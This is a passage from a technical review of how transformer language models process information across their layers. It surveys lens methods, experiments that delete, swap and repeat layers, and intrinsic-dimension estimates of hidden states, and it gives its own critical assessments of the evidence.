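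On translation and on a fill-in-the-blank task, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply from around the middle and then fell, and the Chinese word overtook it in the last five layers. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, however, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's. Wendler and colleagues describe three phases, in which the state moves from an input space through a concept space to an output space. They think the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words than to others, rather than an English translation that the model then works from.

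The first of these phases is hard to distinguish from a failure of the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers. The lens's distribution in those layers had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. The state may contain nothing about the answer yet, or it may contain information that the unembedding cannot decode.

Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it would learn to turn a state that resembles "flower" directly into the Chinese word. The English phase could then vanish from the plot without any change in the model. Later work on other models supports this concern. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the next subsection describes, reports that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens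 tends to show the output instead of that step.

The two boundaries also scale differently with model size. English starts to rise near the middle of all three models. Chinese takes over in the last five layers whether the model has 32 layers or 80, so that boundary moves from a relative depth of 0.84 to 0.94. Lombardo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, where the final phase hardly lengthened as models grew deeper.

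### A lens made from derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens that corrects for changes of encoding without training on the output. Working mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they computed how a small change in the hidden state at layer l and position t changes the final hidden state at that position and every later one. The derivatives form a matrix called a Jacobian, which they averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

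J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

JacobianLens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l))

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. The Jacobian lens's top tokens are the words that a state tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average across contexts. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. At intermediate layers the lens showed "orange", and in the last few layers it showed the next piece of the sentence being copied.

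Their experiments also show the difference between information being present in a layer and the model using it. They split the model's internal representation of a concept into a part built from a few of the lens's word directions, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, which accounted for the other 93% or so. Then they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped in a different item before it answered. Swapping along the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap along the remainder. A probe could in principle identify the sport from the remainder, but the remainder had little influence on the model's answer.

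A property can also shape the output without appearing in a lens. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position. It appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech.

Gurnee and colleagues place the reportable content, which they call a workspace after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Before that range, the lens output is close to noise. Within it, the same concepts persist across neighbouring tokens, and after it the lens mostly predicts the next token. Comparing the lens's word directions between layers also splits the model into early, middle and late blocks. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers exaggerates its sharpness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in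 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the workspace in a band of intermediate layers, but their commentary grew out of exchanges with Anthropic while the work was in progress, so it is not independent confirmation.

All these statistics come from the lens, and the researchers acknowledge that the early layers might look empty only because the lens fails there, so they also tested the onset another way. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a mixture of the input vectors of two country names, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. At each layer, they measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the hidden states for the two unmixed inputs. In early layers, this position shifted gradually as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed near one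 end until the proportions reached a threshold, then jumped to the other.

This makes it less likely that the onset is an artefact of the lens, at least for country names measured at a single position. The experiment provides little evidence about the boundary at 92%. The Jacobian lens coincides with the model's own readout at the last layer, so it must become a next-token predictor by then, and only the steepness of that change could be evidence of a separate phase.

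## Removing, swapping and repeating layers

Researchers can find out what a layer contributes by changing the model's computation, which probes and lenses leave intact, and measuring the effect on the output. They have mostly done this by deleting a layer, swapping it with a neighbour or running it twice. Lad and colleagues developed their four-stage account from such experiments, although much of the evidence for the individual stages comes from other measures.

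### What each intervention tests

Let f_l(h) be everything that layer l adds to the residual stream when its input is h. Normally h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1)). Deleting layer l sends h_(l−1) straight to the next layer:

h_(l+1) = h_(l−1) + f_(l+1)(h_(l−1))

Deleting layer l can change the output both because the layer's contribution is missing and because every later layer receives a different input. Deletion tests whether the model needs the layer when all the other layers stay as they were trained.

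Swapping runs layer l+1 before layer l. Both layers still contribute, so the swap tests whether their order matters. Suppose the residual stream is a single number, starting at 1. Layer A adds 3, and layer B adds whatever the number is when B runs. Running A then B gives 8, and running B then A gives 5. If B always added 2 instead, both orders would give 6. A swap changes the result only if at least one layer's contribution depends on what the other has added.

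Repeating a layer means running it again on its own output. If the layer moves the prediction partway towards its final form, a second pass should move it further. But a layer that converts the state from one encoding to another would probably damage the state on a second pass, because the state has already been converted.

Researchers usually measure damage by the KL divergence between the intact and altered models' next-token distributions, the share of positions where the top prediction stays the same, and benchmark scores. The choice of measure matters a good deal, as the early pruning results show.

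### Pruning

Some of the first results came from attempts to make models smaller. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer by one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and its output, then deleted the layers with the lowest scores. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2-13B without retraining lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 55.0 to 52.2 (the paper's main results table gives 54.7 after removal).

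Pruning harmed text generation much more than multiple-choice performance. When 27% of Llama 2-7B's parameters were removed, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on the summarisation benchmark XSum fell from 19.4 to 0.67. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few given options, so a model can keep its score after losing the ability to write a summary. The published version of the paper includes a separate pruning method for generative tasks, ShortGPT-gen.

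Men and colleagues also tested the last layer of Llama 2-7B by removing all of it or only one part. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose from 7.60 to 13.37 without the whole layer, to 12.35 without only its MLP, and to 7.65 without only its attention. They conclude that the last MLP is in effect part of the readout.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers. For a block of n layers, they chose the position where the hidden state's direction changed least between the block's input and its output. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to chance level. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral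 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family.

Other measures had no flat region. The healed models' next-token loss grew steadily with every layer removed, and Llama 2-70B's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) fell as soon as pruning began. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are critical for storing knowledge and that deeper ones matter more for reasoning. However, at least some of the immediate drop on HellaSwag came from how the layers were chosen. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3-8B by deleting the layers whose individual removal reduced accuracy on the task's training set the least. They removed 22% of the layers while keeping HellaSwag accuracy above 75%.

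### Sixteen models, one layer at a time

Lad and colleagues studied how the effect of an intervention varies with depth in 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with the next one, and ran the model without retraining on one million tokens from the Pile. They report KL divergences and unchanged predictions for the GPT-2 and Pythia models, and results on three benchmarks for all 16.

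The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions when middle layers were deleted or swapped, and swaps did less damage than deletions. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, spreading the output over very many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

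Lad and colleagues take this last result as a sign that some of the operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. But it is weak evidence about the order of the stages. A 24-layer model has 23 pairs of neighbouring layers, and if it has four stages, at most three of those pairs can cross a boundary between stages.

On its own, the deletion curve shows three regions: a sensitive start, a robust middle and a sensitive end. Lad and colleagues place the boundary between their second and third stages inside the robust middle, so that boundary needs other evidence.

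### The evidence for the four stages

The first stage is detokenization, in which early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding because the model fails so completely without it. They also measured the attention from each token to the 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens before it. Attention is heavily concentrated on nearby tokens in early layers, and less so with depth.

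They also looked for "subjoiner" heads, attention heads that join the pieces of a word. They compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form a single word, such as "shenanigans", with sequences that don't end in such a word. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces to the last one, which attends most strongly to the first piece. This pattern doesn't appear in the other sequences, so at least one early head behaves consistently with the account. But attention weights alone don't show that later layers depend on the result, and a gradual decline in local attention doesn't establish where the stage ends.

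The next phase is feature engineering, in which the layers are supposed to build up information about meaning without yet turning it into a prediction. Lad and colleagues trained probes to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Even at its peak, it was below about 65% in every model, compared with 50% for guessing.

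The entropy of the logit lens's predictions stays high over the same layers. Lad and colleagues infer that the features are present but that the model has not yet used them to predict the next token. The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which could explain part of the high entropy.

The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint, where the lens's distribution starts to narrow and to approach the final output. "Prediction neurons" also begin to appear near the midpoint in all 16 models. Multiplying the vector a neuron writes to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's logit, which is used to classify it. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons' share of the layer's neurons peaks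 at roughly 85% of depth, and the lens's predictions approach the final output fastest where that share is rising.

The neuron classification and the logit lens both rely on the unembedding matrix, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Both would miss an early neuron that promotes a token in an encoding that a later layer translates.

To test whether these neurons work together, Lad and colleagues selected 32 of them in GPT-2 XL and trained probes to predict from their activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes using groups of neurons did better than probes using single neurons, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. But a probe with more inputs usually does better, even if the model doesn't combine those neurons in the same way.

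The strongest evidence for a change at the midpoint is in the paper's appendix. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers and compared each layer's output with what it and its neighbours normally produce. In the feature engineering phase, an MLP that ran one place early produced a vector closer to the usual output of the MLP it had displaced than to its own. Its output depended more on its input than on its own weights, as one would expect if neighbouring layers refine the same thing. From about halfway through the model, each MLP produced much the same vector wherever it ran, and that vector was nearly orthogonal to its neighbours' outputs. This comparison uses the layers' outputs directly, without a lens. However, it covers only two models, and their attention outputs changed differently in the second half, becoming more distinct in Pythia and more alike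 in GPT-2.

In the last stage, residual sharpening, the model is thought to remove tokens that no longer fit. Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the final few layers, and the MLPs' outputs grow in norm. Lad and colleagues also took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice in a row (5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on). Repeating a block in the second half of the model made the final distribution narrower than in the intact model. Repeating a block at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark performance, though the plotted results cover only Qwen models on HellaSwag. The narrowing occurred throughout the second half, which also contains prediction ensembling, so the experiment doesn't separate the last two stages.

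If late layers only refine a prediction at one position, a model trained without attention in those layers should still perform well. *ShishuLM* trained models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters with no attention in the top third of the layers, and added some MLPs to make up for the lost parameters. The largest reached a validation perplexity of 10.54, against 10.67 for the ordinary design, and the others roughly matched their counterparts. Performance dropped markedly when less than about half of the attention remained. These results show that a model can do without late attention if it is trained that way from the start, but an ordinary model may still use the late attention it has.

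Lad and colleagues call their four stages of inference a hypothesis. They warn that the boundaries are approximate, that the stages overlap, and that individual tokens can depart from the average pattern. These warnings apply to everything above. The researchers also did not isolate what causes the differences between models. I think the evidence as a whole supports the early and late stages well, but the division of the middle layers less well.

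### Reordering the middle

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes. They worked mainly on Llama 2-7B and BERT-large. They left the first and last few layers alone and altered a growing number of layers around the centre, again without retraining Llama. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

- replacing all the affected layers with copies of the centre layer
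- skipping them
- running them in parallel on the same input and averaging the results
- running them in reverse order
- running them in random order
- running them in parallel three times over, with the average fed back in each time.

All but the first led to a gradual decline. Layers in the wrong order do better than no layers at all, so they still contribute something useful when their inputs come from the wrong layer.

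These reversals bear on the four stages more directly than swaps of neighbouring layers do. Lad and colleagues put the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling near the midpoint, where Sun and colleagues centred their changes. Reversing the middle eight layers of Llama 2-7B runs the layers just after the midpoint ahead of those just before it. If prediction ensembling needed finished features, performance should drop sharply. The gradual decline counts against a strict order between these two stages, at least near their boundary. However, Llama 2-7B was not among the 16 models, and neither study compared reversals across the boundary with equally long reversals on one side of it.

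Order mattered more for some tasks than for others, and scores on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions, fell fastest under most of the changes. In one GSM8K example, the model with parallel layers set up the right calculations but gave 50.50 as the product of 16.50 and 3. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Running layers twice

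Sun and colleagues replaced layers with copies of the centre layer, while Lad and colleagues doubled blocks without removing any layers, though both methods are called repetition. The removal of layers doesn't explain why Sun and colleagues' model failed, since skipping the same layers did much less harm. They found that repeated passes through the centre layer pushed the hidden states away from the region that the middle layers share. When they repeated layers of Llama 2-7B two or three times without removing any, the model still performed below its normal level.

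In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran each possible block of consecutive layers in Gemma 2-2B three times and tested the model on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Repeating any block lowered accuracy, in some cases almost to chance. They then averaged the states from the repeated passes with the state from the normal pass, which keeps the input to the next layer closer to what it received in training. With averaging, the best block in Gemma 2-2B was layers 10 to 13, and the best blocks in the other models also fell at roughly 40–60% of depth.

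The gains from looping were small. WinoGrande accuracy in Gemma 2-2B rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, with a stated uncertainty of 1.3 points on each figure, and Lys and colleagues had used that same benchmark to choose which block to loop. The two Gemma models also improved slightly on most of the other benchmarks, while Llama 3-8B improved on some and got worse on others. Adding random noise of the same size as the change from looping generally gave worse results than looping, which suggests that the extra passes do more than disturb the state. These results modestly support the idea that middle layers refine a shared state.

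Other reports found gains from repeating layers at different depths. *CircuitProbe* (2026) cites work in which duplicating layers 7–9 in Qwen2.5-32B and 12–14 in Devstral-24B, without training, raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5–16%. No known pattern links the position of these blocks to the model's depth. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so its block is just over a tenth of the way through, while Lad and colleagues saw their benchmark gains 80–90% of the way through. These experiments used different models, tasks and ways of repeating layers, so it would be unwise to infer a phase boundary from any one of them.

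Results agree better when the model can adapt through training:

- In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), the best candidates among six four-layer blocks were usually layers 8–11 and 12–15.
- *T^2MLR* (2026) reports that a recurrent pathway through the middle layers consistently beat one through all the layers. Adding the middle pathway to an already trained model of 1.7 billion parameters raised its GSM8K accuracy to 39.9%, compared with 35.8% after the same fine-tuning without it.
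- *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) describes a Llama model that keeps its first and last four layers outside the loop and repeats six in between. It improved on two mathematics benchmarks after further training.

The last design is based on the assumption that the outer layers have a special role, as is the "middle looping" in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). Only the first two results compare different positions for the loop. They show where a loop is easiest to add, but training may change what the layers inside it do.

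### What robustness to deletion leaves open

Deletion can make a layer look more necessary than it is. Suppose a layer adds the same vector of length 10 on every text, plus a vector of length 1 that depends on the text. Deleting the layer removes both, so later layers, which were trained with the constant vector present, may fail even if the text-dependent vector was useless. Mean ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its average over many texts, would remove only the part that varies. Lad and colleagues chose deletion, also called zero ablation, for consistency with their swaps, and they acknowledge that deleting the first layer gives the rest of the network inputs unlike those it normally receives.

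When Gromov and colleagues simply removed the deepest layers except the last, Llama 2-70B's accuracy quickly fell to near chance. After a little further training on ordinary web text, called healing, it did almost as well as the model whose deleted layers had been carefully chosen. The training was too brief to teach the model much, so most of the damage probably came from a mismatch between the remaining layers.

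Deletion can also make a layer look less necessary than it is. If two layers can each retrieve the same fact, deleting either one does no harm, but deleting both loses the fact. The sudden collapse of MMLU scores after a long flat stretch could reflect this kind of backup, but it could also occur if each layer contributes little and the errors from deleting layers accumulate until they become too large.

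Robustness also doesn't show that the middle layers all do the same thing. In Llama 2-7B, copies of the centre layer worked far worse than the original middle layers. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two tests of whether layers are interchangeable. One copies a layer's weights into another layer's place, and the other exchanges the two layers. In GPT-2-Medium, copying a layer into its neighbour's place changed the output by less than 0.10 nats of KL divergence for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, and by 2.60 nats for the first pair. In Qwen3-8B, the average over 32 neighbouring pairs was 1.13 nats.

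In Garcia's tests, swapping two layers was never more harmful than replacing one with a copy of the other, and in two Pythia models the difference in harm grew during training. Layers that can be swapped but cannot replace each other do different work that doesn't depend much on order. A robust middle phase can therefore contain varied layers, and findings about redundancy in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models.

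Some middle layers may not be robust to removal. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from OLMo, a 32-layer model, and tested it on ten datasets. Removing layer 16 reduced accuracy by 66% on average, although that layer barely changes the direction of the hidden state. They prove that such a mismatch is possible, since later layers can amplify a tiny change. Across the middle 28 layers of three models, the correlation between how much a layer changed the hidden state and how much its removal affected performance was moderate at best, and very weak in OLMo. Pruning by cosine similarity, or by Gardinazzi and colleagues' topological criterion, therefore needs to be checked against the actual loss of performance.

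Which layers matter also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced its accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming dataset. Removing layer 23 of Mistral improved its performance on mathematics by about 25% and worsened its performance on programming by about 6%. A deletion curve averaged over general text can hide such differences, so a phase inferred from such a curve should also appear in tests on specific tasks.

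## Measuring intrinsic dimension layer by layer

Points on a rolled-up sheet of paper have three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate a point on the sheet, so the intrinsic dimension of the point cloud is two. Hidden states in a model such as Llama 3 8B have 4,096 coordinates, and researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension at each layer to learn how many independent directions the states vary in. The estimates usually rise in the early layers, reach a peak and then fall. Several groups treat the peak as a phase, but how much it means depends on how the estimators infer dimension from distances between neighbouring points.

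### TwoNN: two distances per point

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that needs only the distances r_1 and r_2 from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional space, almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. TwoNN can therefore estimate the dimension from the ratio μ = r_2/r_1, which tends to be closer to 1 when the dimension is higher.

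Suppose the points around a chosen point are scattered at random in d dimensions with constant density ρ. A ball of radius r has volume ω_d r^d, where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball that just reaches the first neighbour, and the shell between the first neighbour and the second, have volumes

v_1 = ω_d r_1^d

v_2 = ω_d (r_2^d − r_1^d)

Each is the volume one has to search before meeting the next point. For randomly scattered points, v_1 and v_2 are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, with rate ρ. The ratio of two such quantities exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x), whatever the density. Since v_2/v_1 = μ^d − 1, μ exceeds a value m exactly when v_2/v_1 exceeds m^d − 1, and so

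P(μ > m) = 1/(1 + m^d − 1) = m^(−d)

The density has dropped out, which is the main attraction of the method. It follows that P(log μ > t) = e^(−dt), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average of log μ over N points estimates 1/d, which gives

d = N / Σ log μ_i

If five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.08, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, the natural logarithms of those ratios are 0.049, 0.077, 0.095, 0.140 and 0.182. These sum to 0.543, so the estimated dimension d is 5/0.543, or about 9.2. Half of all ratios should fall below 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.014 in fifty, so at high dimensions the estimate depends on very small differences between distances.

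A few isolated points can distort the estimate. Adding a sixth point with a ratio of 3 to the example would lower it from 9.2 to 3.7. Facco and colleagues fit a line to the distribution of the ratios, leaving out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, and take its slope as d. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the slope was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the top 10%. For points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, leaving them out made little difference (14.09 before, 13.91 after). The fitted line and the formula agree on very large samples but can differ on smaller ones, so a report should state which method it used and what share of the points it left out.

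### Too few points, noise and curvature

The derivation requires the density to be roughly constant out to the second neighbour, so the points must be densely sampled. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, which is about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions and about 10^15 times as many in fifty. With 10,000 hidden states in a high-dimensional space, even nearest neighbours are far apart, and the estimate tends to be too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and a related estimator on artificial data of known dimension and found that the underestimate grew drastically as the true dimension increased. Researchers often call their estimates lower bounds for this reason, but lower bounds are useful for comparing layers only if the error is consistent from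 layer to layer.

Noise can raise the estimate. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) generated 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three-dimensional space and added random noise to every coordinate. The curve is one-dimensional, but TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.99 because the noise had spread the points in all three directions at the scale of nearest-neighbour distances. More data makes this worse, because the nearest neighbours move closer together and noise accounts for more of the distance between them. Facco and colleagues simulated 50,000 points on a plane with a little noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 on subsets of about 1,000 points and rose on larger ones.

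Curvature and changes in density cause errors at large scales. On the rolled-up sheet, a neighbourhood that is too wide includes points from the next turn of the roll, whose distances don't reflect the sheet's two dimensions.

The usual remedy is to estimate the dimension at many scales and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate hardly changes. With TwoNN, one widens the neighbourhoods by discarding points, which wastes data. Denti and colleagues proposed GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, which keeps all the points and uses neighbours farther away. In its usual form, μ is the distance to neighbour number 2k divided by the distance to neighbour number k. If the density is constant out to neighbour 2k, the ratio has the probability density

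f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) · μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where the beta function B(k,k) is a constant for a given k. Setting k = 1 gives back TwoNN. For larger k, software searches numerically for the d that makes the observed ratios most probable.

If the estimate is 30 at k = 1, stays near 14 from k = 16 to k = 64, and falls to 9 at k = 512, one would report the plateau value, 14. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the influence of noise. However, *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) points out that TwoNN is more likely to satisfy the constant-density assumption because it uses only the first two neighbours. The plateau value can also be wrong, since a sample can be too sparse at every scale.

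### Expansion and contraction in protein and image models

The first detailed dimension profiles of large transformers came from models of proteins and images. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied three sizes of ESM-2, which fills in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and three sizes of iGPT, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. They averaged the hidden states over each sequence and applied TwoNN to a quarter of the resulting points, a sample size at which the estimate depended less on scale.

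In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension rose in the first third of the layers to about 20, 25 and 32 in the small, medium and large models. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for much of the remaining depth, and rose again near the output. In the two larger iGPT models, it peaked at 28 and 32, fell to about 22 at a relative depth of 0.4, and then rose to a second, lower peak.

Valeriani and colleagues measured how well each layer captured meaning by checking whether neighbouring points shared a label. For proteins, they computed the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives, excluding close relatives. This share rose smoothly through the dimension peak, levelled off at about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers, and fell to 0.4 at the last hidden layer. For images, the share of neighbours with the same class label was highest near the dimension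 minimum, reaching 0.35 in the largest model. They concluded that the models first expand the data, then compress it into an abstract description, and finally decode that description to reconstruct the input. They also proposed using the dimension minimum to choose a layer for other tasks without labels.

Training checkpoints of the medium-sized ESM-2 model fit the idea that expansion and compression develop separately. The early peak appeared first, while the rest of the curve still looked like an untrained model's. The low-dimensional stretch formed later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

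The evidence from language was preliminary. On a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, the intrinsic dimension of Llama 2-70B's representations had three peaks and two valleys across the layers. Neighbouring representations shared a sentiment label most often in the first valley, at a relative depth of 0.3.

### The peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues, whose sampling and shuffling methods an earlier section described, did a much larger study of language using OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. These models all have 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The 20-token texts came from Bookcorpus (a collection of novels), the Pile and WikiText. For each combination of model and corpus, they computed GRIDE over a range of scales k, looked for a plateau in the estimates by eye, and chose a single k from it for all the layers. For ordinary text, k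 ranged from 16 to 128 and was most often 32. Halving or doubling k barely changed the curves.

The estimated dimension was on the order of ten in every model, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, a relative depth of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.5 to 0.7. The exact limits depend on Cheng and colleagues' rule for marking the ends of a peak, but the ten-layer gap between the starting points is too large for the rule to explain. Two models with the same depth and width can therefore have the phase in different places. All five models also had a second peak near the end, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. They did not analyse this second peak further.

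The peak was present in all three corpora and began at nearly the same layer in each, although it was lower on Bookcorpus. Versions of Pythia with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters had similar profiles, and the peak was higher in larger models.

On shuffled text, the estimates stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, the estimates rose at every layer during training, and the profile became more peaked. Both comparisons support the claim that the peak depends on something the model has learned about language, but the scale k often differed between conditions. For Llama on WikiText, k was 64 for ordinary text and 16 for shuffled text. For Pythia at training step 512, k was 4 on two of the corpora, compared with 32 for the finished model. The robustness check covered only a factor of two in k.

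However, the difference in scale can't explain the whole effect of shuffling. For Pythia on Bookcorpus, k was 32 in both conditions, and ordinary text still had the higher peak.

#### Probes, transfer and prediction

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained small probes on five tasks. In two of them, the probe had to identify surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 words it contained. In the other three, the probe had to detect two swapped adjacent words, two clauses in reversed order, or a noun or verb replaced with a random one, as in "a sense of chalk and tranquility".

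Accuracy on sentence length started to fall sharply at the beginning of the peak or just before it. Accuracy on the altered sentences reached or neared its maximum within the peak and mostly stayed level afterwards. Both changes came later in OPT, whose dimension also peaks later. This is better evidence that the changes are linked to the peak than agreement among the other four models, where the changes might all happen around layer 10 for unrelated reasons. Accuracy on word content fell early and then partly recovered after the peak, perhaps because the model needs information about specific words again to make its prediction.

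Cheng and colleagues dropped five further tasks. Three of these tested tense and whether the subject or object was singular or plural, and accuracy on them was close to its ceiling across the layers. The researchers suspected that the probes were relying on accidental cues in the data. If the probes were instead detecting grammar, some grammatical information was available well before the peak in intrinsic dimension.

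Linear classifiers trained to recognise positive film reviews and toxic comments levelled off in accuracy within the peak in intrinsic dimension. The dimension estimates did not use these texts, so the peak predicted which layers would have useful features that a linear classifier could read in new data.

Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the model's average surprisal (its prediction error) was 0.65, with a p-value of 0.01. The correlation between surprisal and the height of the peak was −0.46, with a p-value of 0.09. These p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 15 points come from only five models and the three points from each model are not independent.

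So far, these results show that the peak in dimension coincides with a change in what probes can decode, but not that high dimension helps the model. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension.

### Does meaning form at the peak or in the valley?

Cheng and colleagues place the start of semantic processing at the peak, while Valeriani and colleagues place semantic content in the valley. They tested for meaning in different ways, which may explain much of this disagreement.

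A trained probe can use one informative direction and ignore the rest, but a nearest-neighbour test is affected by every direction in which the points differ. Suppose all positive reviews have the same position along one direction, and all negative reviews are half a unit away. The reviews also vary along 30 other directions, such as topic and style, with a standard deviation of one unit in each. A probe can separate the two groups perfectly. But with 10,000 reviews, a review's nearest neighbours would share its sentiment only slightly more often than chance, because the other 30 directions account for most of the distance between reviews.

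Suppose later layers remove the variation along 27 of those 30 directions. The nearest neighbours are then much closer than half a unit, and almost all of them share the same sentiment. The dimension falls and the neighbour test improves greatly, while the probe's accuracy remains perfect throughout. Both groups would get the results they reported in such a model.

The published curves are compatible with this explanation. In ESM-2, agreement between neighbours was already rising during the peak, and in the language models, probe accuracy remained high after the peak. Confirming the explanation would require applying both tests to the same hidden states from language models. Until then, Cheng and colleagues' results are the better guide to where abstract properties of text become readable, because they cover five language models. Valeriani and colleagues' minimum may still be the better choice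 for tasks that rely on distances, such as searching for similar items.

### How repeated final words change the estimate

The choice of texts can reverse a comparison of intrinsic dimension. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared texts ending in nouns with texts ending in prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Texts ending in nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each type, with 400 texts per word, texts ending in prepositions had the higher dimension.

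Osman and colleagues traced the reversal to the number of texts that end in the same word. Hidden states for the same final word tend to cluster together even when the preceding text differs. When many texts share each final word, a point's neighbours all come from texts ending in the same word, so the estimate describes how context changes that word's hidden state. With few texts per word, the neighbours include states for other words, and the estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to one another. They call the first case the local regime and the second the global regime.

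Let N be the number of texts, n the number of different final words and m = N/n the number of texts per word. In this study, k stands for the farther of GRIDE's two neighbours, and the nearer one is k/2. (Cheng and colleagues use k for the nearer one, so their k = 32 corresponds to k = 64 here.) A point has only m − 1 companions with the same final word. The farther neighbour must therefore end in a different word once k ≥ m, and the nearer one must do so once k/2 ≥ m. The change of regime begins at k = m, or

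n = N/k

With 10,000 texts and k = 128, this is about 78 different words. In the first comparison, the prepositions averaged about 230 texts per word, enough to fill a neighbourhood of 128, while the nouns averaged about four, so the estimates for the two classes measured different things. In the matched comparison, both classes were in the local regime.

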